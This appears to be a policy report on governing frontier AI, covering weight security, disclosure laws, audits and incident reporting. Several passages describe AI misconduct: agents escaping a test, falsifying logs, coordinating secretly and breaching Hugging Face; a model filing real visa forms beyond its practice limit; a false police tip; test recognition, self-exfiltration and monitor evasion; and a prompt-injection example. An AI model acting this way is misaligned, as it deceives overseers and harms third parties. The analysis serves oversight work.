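*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, studied seven American schemes for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Gaps were more common in schemes that lacked a capable lead body, clear requirements, ways of checking compliance or credible penalties. The report then rated four options for AI. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried the options on AI developers.

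| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Enforced standards would require Congress to pass a law and create a new institute in the Department of Commerce. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans. The institute would inspect their sites and have government hackers test their defences, and it could suspend the operations of a developer that failed to comply. This is the only option that covers every high-risk developer and can demand protection against nation states. It is also the most expensive, and strict rules could keep smaller firms out of the market.

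The government could instead buy AI only from developers it has authorised, by extending its existing programme for cloud services. This could be done through purchasing rules, without a new statute. But a developer that doesn't want federal contracts could ignore the rules, and demanding requirements might drive others away. The requirements would also depend partly on how sensitive the government's data are. If an agency used a very dangerous model only to summarise public documents, the developer could face fairly light requirements for protecting weights that a foreign state badly wants.

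Under industry certification, a consortium would write the standards, outside auditors would check members, and a public register would list those that passed. The people writing the rules would know how AI companies work, and members might take the rules more seriously because they had helped write them. But a company that stayed out would lose only some reputation, so the consortium would be tempted to set standards that everyone already meets.

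Under self-regulation, companies would choose their own security measures, and the government would help with standards, intelligence about attackers, security testing and staff vetting. Because the measures would be voluntary, this option would slow innovation the least, but it would also be the least effective at improving security in the companies that care least about it.

A thief who wants a leading model can steal it from whichever developer guards it worst. Suppose five developers have equally good models and each has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights in a year. The chance that at least one does is about 23% (1 − 0.95^5). If all five cut their risk to 1%, it falls to about 5%. If only four do, it is nearly 9%, and probably higher in practice because thieves would target the fifth.

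This favours enforced standards if theft could cause a catastrophe. Mitch and colleagues think a more moderate view of the risk could justify the lighter options. A legislature could also accept an industry certificate for protection against criminals, and have government inspectors check the few developers whose models a state would most want to steal.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot reach SL5 without some help that only a government can provide, including counterintelligence support against foreign infiltrators. It adds that companies have too little commercial reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public, and suggests shared facilities, joint funding or guaranteed government purchases. If this is right, no company could comply with a law that required SL5 but provided no such help.

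### Slower research and fewer outside testers

In a statement quoted in Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, OpenAI said that after the Hugging Face attack it tightened control of its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". The stricter security levels would require much greater sacrifices. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people authorised to access them to a few dozen at most. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

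The SL5 draft requires researchers who study a model's internal workings to work inside an enclave and use only code that has passed testing and review. A small change to an experiment, which takes ten minutes today, might then have to wait for approval. Developers also increasingly want to spread one training run over several sites, but the draft would require large transfers between enclaves to be made on encrypted physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make such training infeasible, and they ask for ideas.

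Security can also get in the way of safety testing. The European Commission's code calls for evaluators to have access, where appropriate, to a model's internal signals and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It acknowledges that this access can itself create a security risk. A company can turn testers away because of that risk, or use it as an excuse. Letting testers work inside the company's secure building would avoid most of the conflict for groups that can send staff there for a month, but a small university team might have to drop out. A regulator that raises security requirements should therefore also require developers to provide and pay for secure rooms for outside testers.

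### Employees and the models themselves

SL2 offers no protection from insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a company at that level. An employee may sell the weights, or hand them over because someone has threatened his family. Training and background checks help, but a more dependable defence is to arrange the work so that no one person can take a copy. This also protects honest employees, because a criminal gains less by blackmailing them.

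The SL5 draft sorts staff into five grades, and those in the higher grades undergo interviews and close monitoring. No one could act alone to perform a critical operation on the weights. Such measures were among the most controversial with RAND's experts, who disagreed about the damage to productivity and company culture.

A model can also act as an insider. Developers increasingly give AI agents access to code, servers and passwords so that the agents can do an engineer's work. An agent pursuing a goal its developer did not intend might attempt what researchers call self-exfiltration, copying its own weights to an outside computer where it could keep running without oversight.

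Most defences against a human thief also help against an AI agent, which has to get the same terabytes past the same output limit. But an agent may work faster than people can watch it, and it may have helped write the security software. METR's template therefore calls for protection strong enough to stop a model that can alter the company's security measures. The SL5 draft notes the danger but leaves measures aimed at it for later versions.

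### If others soon catch up

Critics can object that these security measures protect very little. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones by about four to seven months on hacking tests. A developer might spend years and vast sums on secure buildings to keep a lead of half a year, and a foreign rival could still catch up through its own research.

Even so, those months give defenders time to repair software. Theft can also happen more than once. A rival that relies on its own research may stay six months behind year after year, but if it can steal each new model within two weeks of completion, it will be at most two weeks behind.

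The objection is weakest for models that a developer keeps to itself. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that is close to automating AI research and whose best model is more valuable for internal use than for sale. Outsiders can't distil such a model because they can't query it. If the model speeds up the company's research, the company's lead could grow each month, and a thief could use the model to speed up their own work too.

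The critics are probably right that SL5 would be a waste of money for an ordinary commercial model that an open model will match by next summer. SL3 is easier to justify, since it costs far less and also protects the company's business. But secure buildings and processors take years to develop, so a company has to start on them before it knows how large its lead will be.

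## What developers must disclose about capabilities and risks

Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's servers or test a model it has not released, so they rely mostly on the developer for information about both. Rules on capability transparency require the developer to disclose some of that information to the public and some only to a regulator.

The company with the flaw-finding model explains in its risk plan (which the American statutes call a frontier AI framework) how it decides that any of its models has become dangerous and what it will do then. Its model report covers one model and the results of that model's risk assessments. The company also gives officials a confidential summary of the risks of using its own models internally, including models it hasn't released to the public. An engineer on the safety team who thinks the company has hidden a bad test result can tell the attorney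 general, and the company may not punish her for it.

### What the plans and reports contain

Under SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, a large developer's plan must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the plan every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

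SB 53 doesn't specify how precise a plan has to be. METR's template for such plans gives a precise example, in which a model reaches the tier for hacking if it succeeds half the time on problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect the weights against most thieves. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted the advanced hacking abilities. A reader could compare that plan with a test result. A reader would learn almost nothing from a plan that promised appropriate safeguards for significant hacking ability, yet on a plain reading such a plan could satisfy the act.

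*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety plans of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn from AI risk management and from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. A young industry will score badly against standards from nuclear power, and a thin document does not prove that a company's practice is poor. But the California legislature found in SB 53 that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public.

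SB 53 requires little information about capabilities in the model report. Every frontier developer must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The report need not include a general account of what the model can do. A company could report that its model stayed below the hacking threshold without revealing how close it came. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to describe its model's capabilities, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

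In Europe, developers disclose mainly to the regulator. Those that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice report to the AI Office on their plans and on how they assessed and reduced each model's risks. The plan must estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, which gives officials some warning. The company must also settle its plan at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. An American developer can publish its model report on the day of release, which leaves no time for anyone to object beforehand.

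New York's amended act copies most of California's wording (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois imposes similar duties (LegiScan, bill summary in *IL SB0315*, 2026), and large developers there send their internal-use summaries to the state's emergency agency (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
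|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk plan | Large developers publish it and review it yearly | Same, but the plan must describe practices "in detail" | Large developers publish it and update it yearly | Signatories notify the AI Office of it |
| Model report | All frontier developers publish basic facts by release; large ones add risk assessments | Same as California | Developers publish it before release, with summaries of risk assessments | Signatories report to the AI Office |
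| Internal use | Large developers send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify | Same interval, but a state office must agree to any other schedule | Large developers send regular summaries to the emergency agency | Plans cover models the company uses as well as those it sells |
| Employees | Protection for safety staff; large developers provide an anonymous channel | No section on employees | Protection and an internal reporting process | Existing EU whistleblower law |

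SB 53 requires only large developers to have an internal channel for whistleblowers, though National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) mistakenly lists one among the duties of every frontier developer. A start-up below the revenue threshold still has to publish the basic report, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and tell its safety staff about their rights. However, the act's civil penalty for failing to publish applies only to large developers.

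New York also requires a large developer to file a statement naming its main owners and a contact person before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The state office can require further disclosures by rule.

But the final RAISE Act lacks the rule some supporters wanted most, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred the original bill because it included this ban. Under the final act, a company can truthfully disclose a serious risk, follow a weak plan and release the model anyway.

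### Models that only the developer uses

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. SB 53 did not require a public report during those weeks. That duty begins at deployment, which the act defines to exclude internal use and access for outside testers.

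The confidential summaries are supposed to fill this gap, but a quarterly schedule can miss such a period. If six weeks of internal use began at a random point in a 13-week quarter, there would be a 54% chance (7 ÷ 13) that no summary would be due before the announcement. The act also requires only a summary of any assessment the company has made. An official who receives nothing about a new model may not know whether the company found no risk, has not finished its assessment, or has no new model.

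Maheshwari and colleagues want a company to write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, including its case that this is safe. The report could usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Information about possible insider threats would go mainly to regulators. Under METR's template, companies would start earlier, running quick tests each time a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) doubles, and again before giving new teams access to the model or giving the model new tools.

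Developers may object that their researchers test many experimental versions and that reporting on each one would slow their work. Requiring reports only for substantial increases in capability or risk answers most of this objection. But developers would still decide what counts as substantial, so a regulator would need to define the term or check their decisions afterwards.

### How far to trust the test results

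A truthful report can still mislead if the tests behind it are poor. Some models notice when they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

To see why this matters, suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r in ordinary use but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of its tests, the evaluators will measure a rate m:

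m = r × (1 − a)

A model that misbehaves 10% of the time, but never when it recognises a test, would have a measured rate of 9.8% if it recognised 2% of its tests, 7.9% if it recognised 20.6%, and 1% if it recognised 90%. This assumption is pessimistic, because a model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. But safety test results become harder to interpret as recognition grows, even if every published number is accurate.

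Standard coding benchmarks have other faults. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, a reader cannot tell whether a score overstates or understates a model's ability.

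Other tests are too easy for the best models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A company that set its next capability threshold at 40 hours would therefore need new tests to tell whether a model had reached it.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The exemption is sensible because honest evaluators make mistakes, but it also means that the ban does little to improve the tests. Readers would learn more if developers reported details that SB 53 does not require: how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on and whether it seemed to recognise the test.

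### Auditors, licensed verifiers and resident examiners

The California legislature considered requiring independent audits in 2025 but dropped the requirement from SB 53 in response to opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Illinois law requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

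The developer hires the auditor, who checks whether the company follows its own risk plan. According to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it promised to run, but it is much less useful when the company promised very little.

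The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, in addition to undergoing the yearly audit. The organisation would judge whether a developer's measures reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. It could see unredacted records at any time.

This test is hard to apply. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an attack that kills thousands of people, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. A developer that hires its own verifier has a reason to pick the more optimistic of the two.

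If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model, but the verifier cannot stop a release. The sponsors' summary describes no similar referral for a verifier that considers the safeguards inadequate but sees no imminent danger. That disagreement may be more common, and the bill would need a clear procedure for it.

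Payment creates a conflict of interest in both systems. Only a few companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, so one client might provide half of a verifier's income. The bill tries to limit this conflict by licensing verifiers and having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report yearly on their independence. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* supports those reports as a lesson from finance. A regulator could go further by choosing the verifier and charging the developer. From January 2027, New York will charge large developers proportional shares of the state's cost of administering the RAISE Act, and the same method could pay for audits.

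California has since returned to the idea. Newsom signed one law that sets up a framework for verification organisations and another that creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November 2026 an expert report he had commissioned recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would also set minimum standards, so a company could no longer pass by following a weak plan of its own.

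Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes having a team of examiners work inside each company every day. In its hypothetical example, a company shortens a safety test from six weeks to two. Resident examiners would notice the change and ask about it, while a yearly auditor might see only that the company had completed the test. The examiners would need wide access to confidential work, and after a few years with the same colleagues they might start to share the company's assumptions. Rotating examiners would help with this, but the new ones would know less about the company.

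All these schemes have prerequisites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for a federal framework for not stating what comparable reports and outside audits depend on. For example, an auditor needs an agreed standard to audit against. If a legislature requires audits before such a standard exists, they may be little more than a formality.

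### Employees who report a danger

Staff may know that a company has broken its plan months before an auditor arrives. SB 53 gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Journalists are not on the list of recipients. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

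A large developer must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must update the reporter every month and tell its officers and directors about reports and responses at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in the report does not receive this information.

Suppose a biologist reports that her employer skipped a promised test, and the company dismisses her two weeks later for missing deadlines. In court, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. It might succeed if it had been warning her about deadlines for a year, but probably not if the first warning came the day after her report.

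A programmer who finds the same evidence by accident has less protection, because assessing risk is not part of his job. California's general whistleblower law still covers him if he reports a violation of SB 53. But on a plain reading, he has no right to use the anonymous channel, and he may have no protection if he reports a danger when no law has been broken.

Illinois added SB 315 to its general whistleblower law, which will bar retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. In Europe, the experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter thought existing protections were too limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for anonymous reports. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees tentative signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff could win large majorities of both parties in Congress.

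### How California could carry out SB 53

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical knowledge. In return, the companies disclose evidence, which public bodies can check.

In November 2026 Ziosi and 12 co-authors, led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, examined how to put this into practice. They identify three early decisions that could shape California's system for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the risk plans should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident information. They regard the law as a critical first step, but conclude that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, enough information about serious incidents, and a response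 to AI systems that could take over AI research entirely.

SB 53 makes a company's own plan legally binding, so the attorney general can enforce every precise promise in it. A careful lawyer will therefore advise the company to promise less. Voluntary plans, which carried no such penalty, could be more ambitious. Minimum requirements would reduce this problem, and the FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary 180 days to write them. The requirements would have to specify what a plan must measure without prescribing tests that might become too easy for models within a year.

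The state also needs people who can interpret the results. Since working on the Carnegie report, one co-author has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the disclosures, and another to Anthropic. A member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Regulators and developers are hiring from the same small group of people, which makes it harder to find independent experts.

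### Paperwork, trade secrets and help for attackers

Critics of disclosure laws say that companies will produce long documents without becoming safer. The low scores for existing plans give this some support. Supporters can answer that a published promise lets an employee, an auditor or a court identify a breach, and that a company may look harder for a danger if it has to report the result. The critics are mostly right about laws that let companies choose both what to disclose and who checks it. Outside audits and minimum standards make disclosures more useful but also more expensive.

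Developers also worry about trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact what they need to protect if they keep the original for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what they redacted and why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many important details should stay confidential and that the public could not interpret them without experts anyway. It points to other industries where independent auditors examine private information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. This is a good answer if an auditor can see the redacted material, but SB 53 does not assign anyone outside the company to review it routinely.

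A report could also help criminals, for instance by explaining which requests get past a filter. Evaluators can usually avoid this by publishing the result without the method. A bank that reads "The model completed eight of ten simulated attacks" can judge how seriously to take the model without the report explaining how to carry out the attacks. More dangerous details can go to officials in private, and California and New York both exempt internal-use summaries from their public records laws.

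That secrecy makes it hard to judge the officials. If a developer sends California four alarming summaries in a year and the state does nothing, the public may never find out. SB 53 requires officials to publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about incidents and employee reports, but not about the internal-use summaries. The legislature could also require a count of the summaries received and the follow-up questions asked, which would not reveal anything about a model.

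## Which incidents must be reported, and what follows

Officials learn from incident reports what has gone wrong, sometimes in ways that no developer anticipated in its risk plan. The American state laws require every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report incidents, but only the kinds on a short list. California's officials say the list did not cover the best-known AI failure of 2026.

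### Definitions of an incident

The copy of SB 53 in AGORA lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

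If a foreign government stole the weights of the most dangerous model in California, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft under this act until someone was hurt. The broader July 2025 draft covered theft or tampering that could lead to safety risks, but a late change removed the duty to report where no harm had followed, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

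The second clause depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which an AI agent cost a hospital chain $400 million but injured no one would probably not qualify. Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone suffers harm, and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception "materially" increased the risk.

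Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act uses California's wording for deception. The Act also takes its other definitions from California, and Illinois follows them closely.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including the death of one person.

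The newest definitions come from federal guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), so the guidance uses the terms "SI control incident" and "SI control near-miss", which National Law Review describes in detail.

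| Term | Source | What it covers | Does someone have to suffer harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | California, New York, Illinois | The four events listed above | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer |
| Serious incident | EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Yes, though a breach of rights duties or a disruption of infrastructure is enough |
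| Control incident | Federal guidance | Significant uninstructed actions by AI agents that compromise the limits an operator sets on a task, or human oversight | No |
| Control near miss | Federal guidance | An event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one | No |

### How a control incident differs from a cyberattack

A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both, as when an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems. But a control incident need not involve hacking. The guidance's examples include an agent that moves machinery without authorisation, makes an unauthorised payment or contacts outsiders.

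An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an attacker might use a web page to instruct a shopping agent to send them a customer's card number. It also excludes cases where someone has secretly trained the model to misbehave when it receives a certain signal.

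The reason is that the two problems need different fixes. Suppose two agents each email a customer list to a stranger. The first obeyed an instruction hidden in an invoice, so the company has to block such instructions and find out who sent the invoice. The second sent the list because the stranger could help it finish its task sooner. No attacker was involved, so other copies of the model might do the same, and the company has to examine the model's training and the limits on its access.

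Attacks of the first kind still count as security incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides from May, lists prompt injection and model theft among attacks on AI and puts malfunctions and misuse in a separate category.

The distinction matters little to a victim, though. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because a developer may need weeks to learn whether an attacker was involved. Officials could avoid this problem by accepting one initial report for both kinds of event and classifying it later.

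### Deadlines and recipients

| Rules | Normal deadline | Urgent deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 24 hours, as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for urgent cases, as in California |
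| Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours | State emergency agency |
| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of rights duties; 10 days for a death | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Federal guidance | None, because reporting is voluntary | None | NIST and the NSA |

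Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's 72-hour deadline as markedly different from California's rule. The two states also start the clock differently. If engineers find altered logs on Monday and managers conclude on Friday that a critical safety incident has occurred, a Californian developer could argue that it "discovered" the incident on Friday. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, explains that New York's clock can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be Monday.

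The EU's deadlines run from the day a company learns that its model was involved. A company that signs the code must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code gives a company more time to report a death than a cyberattack, perhaps because an attack can still be spreading.

California and New York can let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if it is at least substantially equivalent. The October guidance probably does not qualify, since it sets no deadline and makes reporting voluntary. New York, unlike California, would still require a copy of every report that a developer sent to federal authorities under such a standard.

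### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI exploited a software flaw during an internal test and gained unauthorised access to the internet, Mission Local reports. They left messages for one another on a message board, falsified parts of their activity logs and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found the board and 700 joined the attack. METR, one of the groups that later investigated, thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

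At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Three of the act's four clauses support that conclusion. The public accounts describe no deaths or injuries, and no damage near a billion dollars. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but that conduct falls under the definition of catastrophic risk only when it comes with harm on that scale.

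The deception clause is much harder to dismiss. Falsifying logs looks like an attempt to subvert a developer's monitoring. The breach began in an evaluation, but the act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. The remaining dispute is therefore whether the agents' conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to do well on a test were not going to cause mass casualties. A critic could answer that hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack while hiding it from their developer, and that the next target might be a power company.

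Snow testified about two weeks before METR published its findings, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. The office's later statement does not address deception. The state's position may be right, but its officials have not publicly answered the best argument against it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

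New York and Illinois would face the same argument over the same words. OpenAI notified European authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research group GovAI. The EU's code expressly sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but this breach fits less obviously among the harms in the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident.

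Under the federal guidance, this was clearly a control incident, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and defeated the limits on their test. Their escape to the internet would have qualified even if they had never accessed Hugging Face. For Hugging Face, it was an ordinary cybersecurity incident except that the intruders were AI agents.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

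In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The model was instructed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, it found the real form online and used that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

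SB 53 would not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the published facts do not suggest that the model tried to deceive Anthropic. Nor was the episode a cybersecurity incident in the usual sense, since the model used a public form in the normal way. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident, because the operator had limited the task to a practice environment. There is some doubt about whether it was "significant". One blank form might be trivial, but 20 filings in two separate months show that Anthropic's controls failed repeatedly.

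Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The tip does not meet California's deception clause, which covers only deception against the developer. A false tip could send armed officers to an innocent person's home, but the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents. If nobody had directed the model to send the tip, the federal definition would probably cover it.

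The EU's definition would probably cover neither case without evidence of serious harm. If the tip had led to a wrongful arrest, the EU might have treated it as a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

### Three delays

A developer can be slow to detect an incident, to tell the victim and to tell the authorities. People often quote a single figure for how long a company took to report an incident, and that figure can combine all three delays.

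Anthropic said it took 72 days to detect the Philadelphia tip, according to TechRadar. The model sent the tip on 18 July, so Anthropic detected it on about 28 September. This agrees with Hoefer's account, in which Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Nearly all of the delay in telling the police therefore came before Anthropic detected the tip. The police criticised the delay, which they put at roughly two months.

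TechRadar also reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach of the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. That figure includes both the time taken to detect the breach and the time from detection to notice, so it does not show that OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to detect a problem, or to report one after detecting it.

The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack before the developer, OpenAI, did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report. But OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, Mission Local reports.

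Reporting deadlines limit only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. If a developer takes 72 days to detect an incident and then uses the full period allowed, the report arrives after 87 days under California's 15-day deadline and after 75 days under a 72-hour deadline, a reduction of about 14%. If better monitoring cut detection to a week, the report would arrive after 22 days even under California's deadline. Legislators who want faster warnings should therefore give monitoring at least as much attention as deadlines.

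Under the federal guidance, developers should monitor the model, the software around it and the network, and keep agents away from the monitoring systems. They should also plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches a place it should not be.

Victims need prompt notice because they may delete their own evidence before they learn of a breach. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. A victim that does so and is notified 84 days after a breach would have six days to save its logs from the day it happened. SB 53 does not require notice to the victim, although other laws on data breaches may. The federal guidance asks developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it used only to reach another target.

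### How a report becomes a repair

California asks on its reporting form for the date of the event, why it qualifies as a reportable incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York asks for the same information. These details are enough to alert an official, but too limited for other developers to learn from the incident.

To find the cause of an incident, investigators need evidence that a developer may otherwise delete. The federal guidance calls for companies to preserve the model's weights, copies saved during training, the test environment, network logs and the actions that controls rejected. The rejected actions are useful because an agent may have tried 40 forbidden connections before finding one that worked. Logs also have to be tamper-resistant because records can be falsified, as they were at OpenAI.

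The original record of an incident may be the only good evidence, because running the test again may not reproduce the failure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a NIST workshop in May that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 200, an investigator who repeats the test 50 times has only about a 22% chance of seeing it again (1 − 0.995^50).

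Keeping every log also creates risks, because logs can contain patients' records, customers' passwords or trade secrets. Participants at the same workshop noted this tension, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans further work on logging and on sharing evidence, but its road map sets no deadlines. A sensible rule might require developers to save the full record of an incident for years and delete routine logs much sooner. This works only if developers detect the incident before they delete the logs that recorded it.

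The guidance then asks people to verify the key facts and cross-check the findings using models from outside the model family involved in the incident. Investigators should also check whether similar agents took part or had the same weakness. Before restarting, the developer should confirm that its new controls would have stopped the incident, for example by replaying the events.

If a developer tries to repair a model during training by penalising it each time a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model could learn either to stop breaking the rule or to avoid the monitor. The guidance calls for recovery procedures that do not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect.

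Outside investigators can ask questions that a company would rather avoid, but only if they are free to. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity had begun in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings about the agents are valuable but reveal little about the managers who could have intervened earlier.

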